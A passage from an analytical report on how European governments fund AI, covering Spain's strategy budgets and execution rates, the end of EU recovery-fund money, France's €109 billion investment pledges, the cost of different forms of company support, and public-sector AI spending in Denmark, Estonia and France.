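| Research "missions" in fields such as health, energy and farming | About €100 million | Groups of companies and research bodies |
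| National neurotechnology centre | €40 million at first | Public research bodies |
| Research networks | €32 million | Universities and research centres |
| Language technologies | Over €30 million | Public bodies by agreement, companies by contract |
| Quantum Spain | €22 million | Public supercomputing network |
| 22 university chairs in AI | €16 million | Universities |
| AI supervision agency | €5 million | The agency itself |
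| Grants for AI in products and services | No separate sum | Small and medium-sized companies |

The listed sums come to about €245 million, or 45 per cent of the component. At least €110 million of that goes to universities and public research centres. The company share can't be calculated, because the government doesn't say how the missions' €100 million is split between companies and research bodies, and the plan gives no total for grants to smaller companies, which could well be the largest item.

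The government pays for most of the measures in the strategy's chapter on AI in the public sector from other parts of the recovery plan, such as those for health, justice and the general modernisation of the administration. This is why public administration seems to receive almost nothing from the €500 million apart from the supervision agency. Measures of the education and universities ministries are also partly funded elsewhere. Treating the €500 million as the cost of the whole strategy therefore underestimates the public sector's share in particular.

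### Spain's 2024 strategy and later changes

On 14 May 2024 the Spanish cabinet approved a new AI strategy. The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Function's *The Government approves the Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024) announces €1.5 billion for 2024 and 2025, in addition to €600 million "already mobilized". "Mobilized" can't mean paid, because only €390 million had reached beneficiaries at the time. The €600 million is the same sum the government announced in December 2020.

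The €1.5 billion is three times the size of the first package and covers only two years. But the purposes that the OECD lists for 2024–2025 add up to just €120 million, or 8 per cent of the headline:

- €50 million for supercomputing
- €21 million for AI in the public sector
- €17 million for AI services to companies
- €12 million for AI talent
- €10 million for Spanish-language data and models
- €10 million for AI in the media sector

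The rest is probably mostly broader programmes that include some AI. The OECD mentions two possibilities, €650 million for the general digitalisation of smaller companies and €150 million for digital talent, and notes that the AI part of the company programmes is hard to separate out. Another €500 million from the RRF supports data sharing within industries, under a plan that the government published later in 2024. Government slides, La Moncloa's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024), confirm that most of the €1.5 billion is European money. They also list €90 million for upgrading the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona, while the OECD lists only €50 million for all supercomputing in the strategy. Other budgets may cover the difference.

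AI in the public sector makes up 17.5 per cent of the €120 million and is much more visible than in the first package. The strategy, *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Function, 2024), presents the public sector as a catalyst and example for private companies. Support for companies, including media companies, makes up 22.5 per cent. However, the €17 million for companies pays for services at a public computing centre, so companies benefit but may not receive any of the money themselves.

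The plans kept changing after 2024. Casadomo (2025) reported that the state research agency would open a €31 million call for AI research projects in May 2025. The budget could rise to €36 million, with at most €2 million per project. This call replaced one the agency had cancelled in 2024, so adding up the two announcements would count the same money twice.

Underside's *Espagne* (2026) reports that the Spanish government announced €100 million in March 2026 for companies and other partners in a cross-border industrial AI project. The project is an "important project of common European interest", a category in which the EU allows larger government subsidies than usual. The sum equals one year of the original Spanish package. It is meant to take prototypes to their first industrial use, which suggests that new money is moving towards companies.

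### Why the two execution rates are not comparable

An execution rate is the share of a planned sum that a government has used. Based on the OECD's table, Germany's rate is 68 per cent (€3.38 billion of €5 billion) and Spain's is 78 per cent (€390 million of €500 million), but the two rates measure different things.

| | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Planned total | €5 billion | €500 million |
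| Money made available | €3.5 billion | €500 million |
| "Spent" in the OECD's table | €3.38 billion (68% of plan) | €390 million (78% of plan) |
| Paid out, March 2024 (Germany) or May 2024 (Spain) | €1.97 billion (39% of plan) | €390 million (78% of plan) |
| Paid out as a share of money made available | 56% | 78% |

Germany's 68 per cent includes commitments; counting only payments, the rate is 39 per cent. But the German total also includes €1.5 billion that the ministries never received and so could not spend. Excluding that money raises the payment rate to 56 per cent, which is the fairest figure to compare with Spain's 78 per cent, if the two have to be compared at all.

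Even then, "reached beneficiaries" may not mean the same as "paid out" does in Germany. If a Spanish university receives a three-year grant in advance, the full amount has reached it on the first day. If a German ministry pays for a similar project in yearly instalments, only a third counts as paid after the first year. The Spanish rate could therefore be higher even if both countries had done the same amount of research.

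Spain's rate also depends on which total is used. It is 65 per cent of the €600 million that Spain first announced and 72 per cent of the €540 million in the recovery plan.

Germany planned to spend its money by 2025, and about three quarters of the budget years from 2019 had passed. Spain had planned to invest everything by the end of 2023, so it was further along but also further behind its own schedule. Spain was also under more pressure to spend because RRF money expires. A German ministry that misses a target can often ask for the money again in the next budget, while a Spanish one risks losing it. This pressure probably raises the Spanish rate, which doesn't measure the quality of the projects.

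### What happens when RRF payments end

Governments had to reach their last agreed milestones under the RRF, a temporary fund, by 31 August 2026, and the Commission can make payments only until 31 December 2026. Packages that rely on the fund will then lose their main source of money.

It matters most for costs that recur. A supercomputer remains after the grant has ended, though someone still has to pay for its electricity and staff. A professor's salary simply stops unless another budget takes it over. Spain anticipated this to some extent in its recovery plan:

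- University chairs receive money for three years and must then support themselves. Applicants had to explain how, and their answer counted in the selection.
- Research networks can't receive RRF money beyond the fund's lifetime. After that the government expects to pay for them from a growing research budget, perhaps with some private income.
- Researchers receive grants of up to three years only if a university or research centre agrees to give them a stable job afterwards.

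These conditions are sensible, but they pass the cost on to universities and to future budgets that no parliament had approved at the time. The neurotechnology centre in Madrid is the clearest example. It is supposed to receive €200 million over 15 years, but the RRF provides only the first €40 million, so the other €160 million has to come from elsewhere.

Regional projects also depend on the EU's Recovery and Resilience Facility (RRF). A Spanish programme of thirteen AI and data projects has about €345 million for 2023–2026, of which the RRF pays €258 million and the regions €87 million. To continue at the same level without the RRF, the regions would have to pay about four times as much.

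Many programmes in the wider digital budget end at the same time. According to the European Commission, 87 per cent of the measures in Spain's national digital roadmap expire by the end of 2026, and they account for €26.23 billion, or 98 per cent of the total budget. The Commission found that 66 per cent of Germany's measures, worth €15.33 billion, also expire by then. These figures cover all digital measures, including broadband, and some measures end because the work is finished. Still, a country where almost the whole budget runs out in the same year has to replace nearly all of its AI funding.

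Germany is less exposed, since most of its AI package came from the federal budget. It used its recovery plan for related projects, such as about €560 million for a European cloud computing project. Slovenia is in between. To keep its yearly AI spending at the old level, it has to replace €13 million a year, which is more than its other sources provided. Lithuania and Romania also told the OECD that the RRF and other EU funds had been instrumental for their AI programmes. It is unclear how much they stand to lose, because AI projects in the RRF are not specifically tagged.

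Slovenia, Portugal and Croatia have new or draft strategies that run to 2030 or beyond. Sweden has announced a dedicated AI strategy to follow the digital strategy it published in May 2025. A fixed sum for several years would be a change for the Swedish government, which has relied on annual budget bills. None of these countries can use RRF money after 2026. They will have to rely on national budgets, other EU programmes and, from 2028, whatever the next long-term EU budget offers, so the later years of any headline total are the least certain.

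## Money for private companies

The public budgets behind national AI strategies are small compared with the private investment that governments announce alongside them. In February 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced €109 billion for AI in France, mostly investment that companies said they would make. This figure is not directly comparable with Germany's federal programme, which is public money and less than a twentieth of the size.

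When the state supports companies, it pays a grant, gives up tax or takes the risk on a loan, all of which cost it something. Companies' own investment costs the state little directly, but the companies decide whether it happens. Headlines often combine the two, as do some official documents.

### Who pledged the €109 billion

Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, described the sum as foreign and French private investment for "the years to come". The French state's own AI strategy costs €2.4 billion according to the Sénat, or about 2 per cent of that sum.

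Most of the pledges in this table come from a list that Stargardter compiled for Reuters. The figure for Iliad, a French telecoms group, comes from Capacity's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance*.

| Investor | Pledge | Purpose and terms |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Up to €50 billion | A data-centre campus, over an open-ended period |
| Brookfield (Canada) | €20 billion | AI projects |
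| Fluidstack (United Kingdom) | €10 billion | First phase of a supercomputer, under a memorandum of understanding |
| Amazon (United States) | €6 billion | Cloud infrastructure by 2031 |
| Digital Realty (United States) | Up to €6 billion | Data centres around Paris and in Marseille |
| Apollo (United States) | $5 billion (about €4.8 billion) | First tranche for AI-related energy projects |
| Iliad (France) | €3 billion | AI infrastructure |
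| Equinix (United States) | €630 million | Part of a €750 million pledge for eleven data centres |

These pledges add up to about €100 billion if every upper limit is counted in full. The upper limit of the Emirati pledge alone is almost half of the €109 billion. Iliad is the only French investor in the table. Not all of the money was new, since Amazon had already announced more than €1.2 billion of its €6 billion in May 2024.

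None of the eight pledges is a French budget item. But "private" is a poor description of the largest one, because Abu Dhabi's state investment company co-founded MGX, the Emirati fund behind it. The same project may also include some French public money. In May 2025 MGX formed a joint venture for the campus with the AI company Mistral, the chipmaker NVIDIA and Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, according to École polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025). It is unclear how much Bpifrance is contributing.

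Under the heading "more than €109 billion", the French foreign ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères, 2025) lists the Emirati and Amazon pledges together with €20 billion from the European Commission for gigafactories (very large computing centres) and €200 billion of public and private investment across Europe. The €200 billion can't be part of a €109 billion total. The ministry probably collected everything announced at the summit, but a reader could easily conclude that the EU had paid for part of the French figure.

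Warso (2026), in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, divides the European €200 billion into €50 billion that the Commission assembled from existing programmes and €150 billion that private investors pledged over five years.

The French state mainly gives data-centre developers practical help. The Direction générale des entreprises (2025), part of the economy ministry, advertises a dedicated task force, simpler rules and a list of 63 suitable sites. The state-owned electricity company EDF offers some of its land.

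This costs the budget little, but electricity that a data centre uses is not available to anyone else, and France needs more of it for transport and industry. The Shift Project, a think tank that works on decarbonisation, estimates in *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026) that data centres could use 80 terawatt-hours a year by 2035 on a high growth path, twice as much as all electrified transport would use that year. It warns that France's current electricity surplus could disappear by then.

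### What investors have built since

The French government measures progress in sites and electricity rather than in euros. According to the Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), developers had secured 26 of the 63 sites by the end of January 2026. They were seeking 28.6 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power in total and had both a site and a grid commitment for 5.8 GW, or 20 per cent. These figures also cover projects from other investment summits, so they don't show how much of the €109 billion is on track.

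The individual projects are at very different stages:

- **The Emirati campus** at Fouju, south-east of Paris, has a grid contract. RTE (2026), the grid operator, promised 240 megawatts (MW) by the end of 2027 and a second stage of 700 MW before the end of 2029. The joint venture has also appointed the builder Eiffage and expects the first phases to operate from 2028, World Construction Network reports. But Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l'avenir* (2026), an opinion piece from October, complains that court challenges are blocking the project.
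- **Fluidstack** originally planned to have its supercomputer running by 2026. Instead it has withdrawn from the €10 billion project to concentrate on the United States, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026). The local authorities have reopened the site to other bidders.
- **Iliad** has a joint venture, OpCore, that entered exclusive negotiations with EDF over a data centre on the site of an old power station. OpCore would invest about €4 billion.
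- **Mistral**, which announced a supercomputer at the summit, is building a 44 MW data centre south of Paris. Its first deployment is already running with 18,000 processors, according to NVIDIA, which supplies them.

Fluidstack's withdrawal removes about 9 per cent of the €109 billion unless another developer takes over. The gap could be much larger at Fouju. Akin's *Nvidia and MGX to Establish What Will Be Europe's Largest AI Data* (2025) puts the reported cost of the campus at €8.5 billion, 17 per cent of the €50 billion headline figure. In June 2026 the partners announced a second site that would double their initial investment, according to Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026). If the €8.5 billion figure is right, the total would be €17 billion, and the remaining €33 billion would have to come from later phases.

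Companies have started to build, but the visible construction is a small fraction of the €109 billion they pledged, so that figure does not represent money invested. The gap is not surprising after less than two years, because large data centres take years to connect to the grid.

The 2025 pledges are easy to confuse with a new round from the Choose France investment summit in June 2026, where companies promised some €93 billion across 71 projects, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*. Up to €75 billion of this is from the Japanese investor SoftBank, though *Choose France 2026* (Nachez) describes only SoftBank's first phase of €45 billion as a firm commitment. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, gives a higher total for the same summit, which looks very much like the €109 billion of the year before. Chang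 also reports that officials and investors warn that grid constraints and permits could delay the projects.

### What each form of support costs the state

Most support for companies in national AI strategies is more conventional than the French help for data centres. About two thirds of member states told the OECD that they help companies adopt AI, and about two thirds help start-ups find finance. In both cases, most programmes cover digital technology or innovation in general.

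Grants are the simplest form of funding. Brussels offers small firms up to €80,000 for generative AI projects. It also offers firms vouchers of up to €10,000 to experiment with AI at a research centre. Slovenia gives small and medium-sized companies up to €100,000 for digital projects, including AI. Hungary was planning vouchers that would cover 60–80 per cent of project costs for up to 200 companies.

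Some governments pay for advice instead. In Wallonia, a company gets 45 hours with an AI expert, who looks at its data and suggests projects. Denmark gives smaller companies grants that they mainly use to hire private advisers. The EU and national governments also co-fund more than 150 European Digital Innovation Hubs, which let companies test technology before they buy it. The consultant or hub receives the money, while the company benefits from the service. The companies aren't always small, as one Austrian hub is free for firms with up to 2,999 employees.

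In equity funding, the state buys shares in a company, directly or through a fund. Greece has a €200 million "fund of funds", which invests in private funds that choose the companies. Spain's Next Tech Fund has €4 billion. Neither fund is only for AI, so their totals are a poor measure of AI spending.

Public banks can also lend to AI companies. The European Investment Bank, which the EU member states own, is considering a loan of about €1 billion to Mistral for a €3 billion computing project. EIB's *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026) listed the loan as under appraisal in July, so the bank had not yet committed to it.

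A tax credit lets companies subtract part of an investment from their tax bill. The companies choose what to buy, and the cost to the state depends on how many claim the credit. The credit appears in the public accounts as lower revenue, so a search for AI spending can miss it.

An invented example shows why these instruments shouldn't be added together. In each case the government announces €1 million of support:

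| Form | What happens | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A company receives €1 million and keeps it | €1 million |
| Advice | Consultants receive €1 million for helping companies | €1 million |
| Tax credit | Companies spend €2.5 million on equipment and subtract 40 per cent from their tax | €1 million |
| Equity | A public fund buys shares for €1 million and later sells them for €600,000 | €400,000 |
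| Loans | The state lends €1 million for five years at two percentage points below the market rate, and borrowers fail to repay a tenth | About €200,000 |

The state could also make a profit of €500,000 if the fund sold the shares for €1.5 million. A country that supports companies mainly through loans and equity can therefore announce far more funding than one that gives grants, at the same cost to taxpayers. But a loan is worth less to a company than a grant of the same size, because the company has to pay it back.

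### The Danish pool and the meaning of leverage

Denmark's 2019 strategy included a DKK 20 million pool for AI companies, which private investors were to match. This one-to-one leverage is lower than the three to one that Spain assumed for its first AI strategy.

The ratio doesn't show whether the public money brought in the private money. That depends on how much the same companies would have raised without the pool. Nobody can observe this amount directly, but we can work out what different amounts would imply. In each row of the table, the companies end up with DKK 40 million, half of it private.

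| Private investment without the pool | Extra investment because of the pool | Extra investment per public krone |
|---|---|---|
| DKK 0 | DKK 40 million | 2 |
| DKK 10 million | DKK 30 million | 1.5 |
| DKK 20 million | DKK 20 million | 1 |
| DKK 40 million | DKK 0 | 0 |

The official leverage is one to one in every row. A claim that DKK 20 million "creates" DKK 40 million of investment assumes the case in the top row, where private investors would otherwise have invested nothing. In the third row, private investors put in what they would have put in anyway, so the only extra money is the state's. In the last row, the pool replaces private investors who would have bought all the shares.

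The matching rule makes the outcome in the top row less likely. Investors will only put in their own money if they think a company is promising, and some of them would presumably have invested in such a company without the state. This makes it hard for a government to get both high leverage and a large extra effect. However, the rule also prevents officials from putting public money into companies that no private investor believes in.

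The same test applies to France, where part of the €109 billion would surely have come without a summit or a task force. An industry representative told the Assemblée nationale that data centres renting space to many customers were growing by just over 10 per cent a year. Amazon's earlier pledge also suggests that some of the investment would have come anyway.

Warso raises this question about the €150 billion of private money in the European announcement. Venture capital for European AI companies rose from just over $10 billion in 2024 to about $17.5 billion in 2025, which Warso thinks may reflect a maturing market and high American valuations. The pledges could also have contributed, but because the growth may have these other causes, it is weak evidence that the announcement had an effect.

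### Italy: three totals that don't add up

Italy reports about €800 million for AI over 2024–2026, has a law that allows up to €1 billion of equity investment, and runs a tax credit scheme nominally worth €4.41 billion. These sums differ in kind and may overlap, so they should not be added into a €6.2 billion total and compared with Germany's smaller programme.

The equity investment comes under Italy's AI law, Law 132 of 2025, which took effect that October. Article 23 allows the state's venture capital support fund to invest up to €1 billion in companies that work on AI, cybersecurity, quantum computing and related fields such as telecommunications. The money would come from this fund, which existed before the law, and the law rules out new costs for the public budget, with one small exception.

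The amount is also a maximum, so the fund could invest only €50 million and still comply with the law, and all of it could go to a cybersecurity company. It is unclear how much the fund has invested in AI companies so far.

The small exception is for public administration. Italy's foreign ministry gets €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026 to try out AI in its services. The €600,000 total is less than a thousandth of the equity ceiling. Other Italian authorities may well pay for AI from their ordinary budgets, which this total doesn't include.

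The Transition 5.0 plan is much larger. It gives companies a tax credit when they buy digital equipment that reduces their energy use. The OECD lists AI as one of several technologies that qualify, along with collaborative robots, connected sensors, blockchain and cloud services. It puts the plan at €4.41 billion, while the Italian industry ministry announced €6.3 billion. The OECD's figure is exactly 70 per cent of the ministry's, so it probably leaves out part of the plan, most likely the support for companies' own renewable energy.

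Estimating how much of Transition 5.0 goes to AI requires knowing what the companies bought. Even then, a tax office would struggle to separate out the AI. A modern packaging machine may use AI to spot damaged boxes, for example, but the company claims the tax credit on the machine's full price. If AI made up 5 per cent of Transition 5.0, it would come to €220 million. At 18 per cent, it would equal the €800 million that Italy reports for AI.

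| Italian measure | Sum | Who it is for | How much is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition 5.0 | €4.41 billion | Companies | Unknown |
| Equity under the AI law | Up to €1 billion | Companies | Unknown, shared with other technologies |
| Future Artificial Intelligence Research foundation | €114.5 million | Research, with industry partners | All |
| Foreign ministry trials | €600,000 | Public administration | All |

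Companies get nearly all of the money in the table, but the AI share of the two company measures is unknown, while the research foundation works only on AI. If a tenth of each company measure went to AI, companies would still receive more than four times as much as the foundation, but at 2 per cent the amounts would be roughly equal. The table is also incomplete, and the €800 million comes without a breakdown that would show the actual split. Italy probably favours companies over its administration, but the available figures don't support a precise percentage.

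### Arguments for and against paying companies

Economists call AI a general-purpose technology because it can be useful in almost any industry, as electricity and computers are. Companies tend to invest too little in such technologies because others get some of the benefit. For example, a furniture maker might decide against spending €50,000 on an AI system that plans deliveries because it would save the company only €40,000. But the company's suppliers and competitors would gain another €30,000 by learning from the attempt. The project would therefore be good for the economy as a whole, and a grant of €15,000 would be enough to make it worthwhile for the company.

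Now suppose that the system would save the furniture maker €60,000. The owner would buy it anyway, but would still gladly accept €15,000 from the state. The application form looks the same in both cases. The argument for company support is sound in theory, but the main difficulty is that a ministry can rarely tell which companies need the money.

The case for public funding is strongest for small firms. The OECD reports that only about 13.5 per cent of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2024, and smaller firms lag behind larger ones. They often lack the skills and money to try it, and may not know what it could do for them. Start-ups also have a problem with finance. EU start-ups in AI attracted €9.15 billion of venture capital in 2024, while more than 90 per cent of the world total went to the United States.

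But the share of companies using AI was only around 8 per cent a year earlier. Vouchers and advisers are unlikely to have caused much of such a large increase in one year. Many companies evidently adopt AI once the products are good and cheap enough, and a grant to one of them pays for something it would soon have done anyway.

There is some good evidence from outside AI on whether grants increase company investment. In *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (2014), Bronzini and Iachini studied research grants to companies in northern Italy. Only proposals above a certain score received money, so they could compare firms just above the cutoff with similar firms just below it. Overall, the grants didn't significantly increase investment. Small firms did invest more, but only by about the amount of the grant, so they added little or no extra money of their own. Larger firms did not invest more.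 If AI grants work similarly, a €10,000 voucher for a small workshop is more likely to increase investment than a tax credit for a large manufacturer.

Evaluations of AI support itself are rare. France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, examined the French AI strategy in November 2025. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the government from July 2026, the opposition member of parliament Valentin quotes its finding that several priorities, including help to spread AI through the economy, had been carried out only "in a very limited way" or not at all. Valentin chose the quotation to criticise the government, but it still suggests that the problem in France was mainly that the state hardly tried to support ordinary companies, rather than that the support failed.

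Another objection is that the money ends up with foreign suppliers. Observatoire des multinationales' *Behind the data center boom in France* (2026) argues that French data-centre policy mainly benefits large American technology and finance companies, while French builders and electricity firms get a smaller share. The European Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to operate 65 per cent of Europe's data centres by 2028, according to Kloetzli's *Data centers en France* (2026). Support for European companies can also go abroad. Blockport's *Mistral AI to open Nvidia-powered Bruyeres site in Q2 2026* reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million for its data centre near Paris, part of which pays for NVIDIA's chips.

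Many strategies aim both to make companies more efficient and to build a European AI industry, and they pay for both from the same programme. If a furniture maker spends its subsidy on an American software subscription, the software may help it deliver on time and waste less fuel as well as any other would, and the savings stay in Europe. But the subsidy does very little to build a European AI industry.

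## Money for public administration

Public administration's share of national AI spending is the hardest to identify, because most of the money comes from outside the AI strategy. Public authorities usually pay for software from their general IT budgets, for larger projects from digital government programmes, and for employees' time from their payroll budgets.

In a hypothetical city, the supplier of office software adds an AI assistant and raises the yearly price from €1 million to €1.15 million. Two employees spend part of their time preparing data, which costs €70,000 in pay, and the personnel department spends €20,000 on courses. The national AI strategy contributes a €50,000 grant for a chatbot. Taxpayers pay €290,000 for AI in total, but only the grant, 17 per cent of that, is counted as AI spending. An OECD estimate of all AI investment includes the pay of public-sector IT staff, which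 national strategies normally leave out.

### How many measures come with money

For *Policy initiatives for Artificial Intelligence-enabled government* (2023), van Noordt, Medaglia and Tangi read 26 strategies from 25 European countries and marked every measure explicitly meant to help public administrations use AI. They found 816. They then sorted the measures into types, and because one measure can belong to several types, they ended up with 1,050 labels. These are some of the types:

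| Type of measure | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better access to data and better data management | 177 | 16.9% |
| Ethical principles and guidance | 126 | 12.0% |
| Partnerships with companies | 121 | 11.5% |
| Skills of civil servants | 98 | 9.3% |
| Tests and pilot projects | 66 | 6.3% |
| Funding | 49 | 4.7% |

At most 6 per cent of the 816 measures are labelled as providing money, since there are only 49 funding labels and some may belong to the same measure. The share of measures with a budget may be higher, because a government can pay for a training course without mentioning the cost in the strategy.

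Some of the 49 don't provide any money either. The Polish government wrote that every ministry and municipality should, in principle, spend at least 10 per cent of its procurement budget on AI, which would redirect existing money. The Latvian entry describes an Estonian grant scheme and recommends copying it. In Portugal, the money was for 19 research projects that universities carried out with public bodies.

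Van Noordt and colleagues call the lack of funding surprising, because public bodies often name money as an obstacle to innovation. They also suggest that governments may set out the funding in other documents. The Estonian strategy supports this explanation, as the government planned to pay for AI pilots through its existing funds for digital government. The low count is therefore weak evidence that administrations get little money for AI, since strategies may not include all of it.

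### Denmark: a small earmark and a larger fund

In 2019, Denmark earmarked DKK 60 million for the public and private sectors together, and the measures for public administration were modest. AI Watch, the Commission's AI monitoring service, lists better public data, talks with universities about courses for civil servants, and a national innovation centre to share experience from research and projects.

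The government later cut the budget from €9.2 million to €5 million, according to the European Commission's *Denmark AI Strategy Report*. The €9.2 million is almost certainly the same DKK 60 million, converted at the strategy's mistaken exchange rate. The cut was therefore about 38 per cent if the €5 million is correct, or 46 per cent if it contains the same error.

The Danish government planned much more money for administration outside the earmark, through a DKK 200 million fund for municipalities and regions. The *Fact sheet on the Danish National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* calls this sum an "ambition" rather than an allocation. The fund was to run from 2019 to 2022, or DKK 50 million a year, compared with DKK 6.7 million a year for the strategy's own initiatives. The fund and earlier initiatives together came to DKK 410 million.

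The administration's share depends heavily on whether we count this fund. The table compares the fund with the DKK 60 million earmark and the DKK 295 million that the government allocated to research on digital technologies, but leaves out the small investment pool for companies. Because it is unclear how much of the earmark was for administration, the table shows the results if none of it or all of it was.

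| Money counted | Administration's share if it gets none of the earmark | Administration's share if it gets the whole earmark |
|---|---|---|
| Earmark and research only | 0% | 17% |
| Also the DKK 200 million | 36% | 47% |
| Also the full DKK 410 million | 54% | 61% |

The middle row is probably the fairest. Neither the fund nor the research money was only for AI, so counting one without the other would be inconsistent. The DKK 410 million is less suitable because it includes older initiatives. Even the middle row covers plans for digital technology in general, and the share of AI in them is unknown.

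The OECD reports €17.5 million (about DKK 130 million) for 2024–2027, nearly five times as much per year as the 2019 earmark. The Danish news agency Ritzau reported that the newer AI strategy has more than DKK 100 million until 2027, which is probably the same money. The finance minister, Nicolai Wammen, wants AI to reduce administrative work so that more public employees can spend their time with citizens.

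But part of this money goes to Danish language models, which public bodies and companies could use for chatbots. Universities and the Alexandra Institute, a research and technology organisation, develop the models, so research bodies receive the money even where it is meant to improve public services.

Denmark also has a digital strategy for the same years, which provides DKK 800 million for 25 initiatives, according to Invest in Denmark's *Responsible AI in focus*. If the AI money is part of this sum, it makes up about a sixth. Some of the rest may also pay for AI, for example when an agency replaces an old case-handling system with one that sorts letters automatically.

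### Estonia: €12 million or €95 million

Estonia has had three AI plans, known as "kratt" plans, since 2019. The first, for 2019–2021, had a budget of about €10 million, and the second, for 2022–2023, had €20 million. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications' *Tehisintellekti tegevuskava 2024–2026* promises at least €85 million for the third. The yearly average rose from about €3.3 million to €10 million and then to more than €28 million.

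The OECD gives €95 million for the third plan. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) gives €60 million, citing the plan itself. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the auditors may have left out some of the broader training and research programmes. At €60 million, Estonia would spend about €14.60 per head a year, the same as France when France's other sources are included, and would no longer have the clear lead it has in the OECD's figures. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, a database of AI policies, marks budget information for the Estonian strategy as "not available".

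Estonia is unusual in giving budgets for most of its public-sector measures. Added together, they come to €41.6 million:

| Measure | Budget |
|---|---|
| Funding for AI projects in public bodies | €12 million |
| Competence centre for the public sector, companies and researchers | €9.8 million |
| AI plans in at least 70 public bodies, and the work to carry them out | €9.7 million |
| Bürokratt, a shared chatbot for public services | €5.8 million |
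| A person responsible for AI in each ministry | €1.6 million |
| Eight smaller measures | €2.7 million |

This is 49 per cent of the ministry's total of €85 million. But according to the National Audit Office of Estonia, only €12 million is directly for creating AI solutions, which matches the first row. On that narrower definition, administration gets 14 per cent of the ministry's total, or 20 per cent of the auditors' total.

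The 49 per cent doesn't show that Estonia favours its administration over companies, because the companies' share is unknown. In the chapter on the private sector, the ministry sets targets, such as 38 demonstration projects in AI and robotics, but gives a budget for only one measure, a €160,000 study. It also plans grants of €15,000–50,000 for 15 pilot projects in companies, which would cost at most €750,000. It gives no sums for most of the other measures.

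EU money also makes the spending harder to measure. The ministry says the state budget already covers the sums in its plan, but it marks several measures as paid from the RRF or the European Social Fund. The auditors found that EU grants pay for most new AI solutions. The European Commission's *Bürokratt programme and national virtual assistant platform and ecosystem* lists €53 million of RRF money for two Estonian projects combined. One is the state's virtual assistant, and the other appears to be the central management of basic IT services and their move to the cloud. Counting the full €53 million as AI spending would give a larger sum than all the public-sector measures in the AI plan combined.

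#### What the Estonian money has achieved

The ministry reported 130 AI projects in the public sector by the end of 2023 and set a target of 300 solutions by the end of 2026. The auditors doubt the figure of 130. The ministry had not updated its list of projects for two or three years, the list included systems that public bodies no longer used, and several experts said many of the entries were not AI.

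Of the 48 public bodies that answered the auditors' questions, 20 had developed AI solutions, and fewer than 30 solutions were in active use. Most solutions were still being tested and did not bring significant savings, better services or faster decisions. Among the 20 bodies with AI solutions, 95 per cent named a lighter workload for staff as a benefit, but only 45 per cent named lower costs.

The chatbot Bürokratt had cost more than €6 million by May 2025, and ten public bodies used it, which works out at more than €600,000 each. The target is 100 public bodies by the end of 2026. Most of the development cost doesn't rise with each new user, so reaching the target would reduce the cost per body to about a tenth of that, plus the cost of adapting and running the chatbot.

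The Estonian approach is weakest on running costs, because EU grants can pay for the first version of a system but usually not for maintenance and upgrades. A public body that can't find the money elsewhere has to let the system go out of date, and the auditors think this partly explains the abandoned projects on the ministry's list. Of the 48 bodies, 37 had no strategy or plan for AI, so many of them had not set aside money for it.

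The survey was part of a joint audit by twelve European audit offices. In the foreword to the joint report, *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), the European audit offices' organisation EUROSAI describes governments moving from pilots to full-scale use. Estonia has a strong reputation for digital government, but it had barely begun that move a year earlier.

The Estonian government started another programme, Eesti.ai, in 2026. It aims to double labour productivity by 2035 and increase GDP by 50 per cent within ten years (Institute of Central Europe, 2026). According to Estonia.ee's *Estonia launches AI initiative to double productivity*, the money was to come at first from existing support programmes and EU funds, with budget changes planned for later in 2026. Adding the cost of Eesti.ai to the €85 million could therefore count some of the same money twice.

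### What deployment costs in France

Three French government inspectorates, for finance, administration and social affairs, examined AI across the public sector in April 2026. Letier, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques*, give these amounts for 2023–2025:

| Public body | Money committed to AI |
|---|---|
| Ministries | €26.2 million |
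| France Travail, the public employment service | €18.7 million |
| DINUM, the government's central digital department | €8.7 million |
| Total | €53.6 million |

The total is about €18 million a year, equivalent to 7 per cent of the €250 million a year that the OECD reports for the French AI strategy. This percentage only compares the size of the two sums, which may not overlap. The inspectors' figures also leave out municipalities and hospitals. Still, they are low for a state of this size, and the inspectors call French funding fragmented and low compared with that of large companies.

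One employment agency accounts for more than a third of the total. Projects are also unevenly spread across ministries. DINUM counted more than 140 AI products in central government, with between 0 and 74 projects per ministry. Among local authorities, 90 per cent of the large metropolitan areas have started to use AI, while 73 per cent of municipalities with fewer than 3,500 inhabitants have no AI project.

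The inspectors found that costs are hard to estimate and often higher than forecast. Much of the cost recurs every year. Public bodies also have to pay for legal compliance, data security and work on outdated IT systems. MAREVA 2, the French state's standard method for assessing the value of digital projects, does not include indirect costs, later changes to a system or its lifetime cost. A ministry that uses it could therefore approve a chatbot based on the purchase price and learn about the other costs only later.

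Some public bodies have benefited from AI. On one public-service website, AI that helps staff search documents cut the average reply time from 19 days to three. The town of Plaisir, near Paris, used to lose 55 per cent of calls to its municipal services and now loses 8 per cent with a conversational AI agent. The legal department of the economic and finance ministries halved the time it spends searching documents. But none of these gains reduces a budget by itself. If a lawyer finds a ruling in one hour instead of two, the ministry still pays the same salary and benefits only if the lawyer uses the saved hour well.

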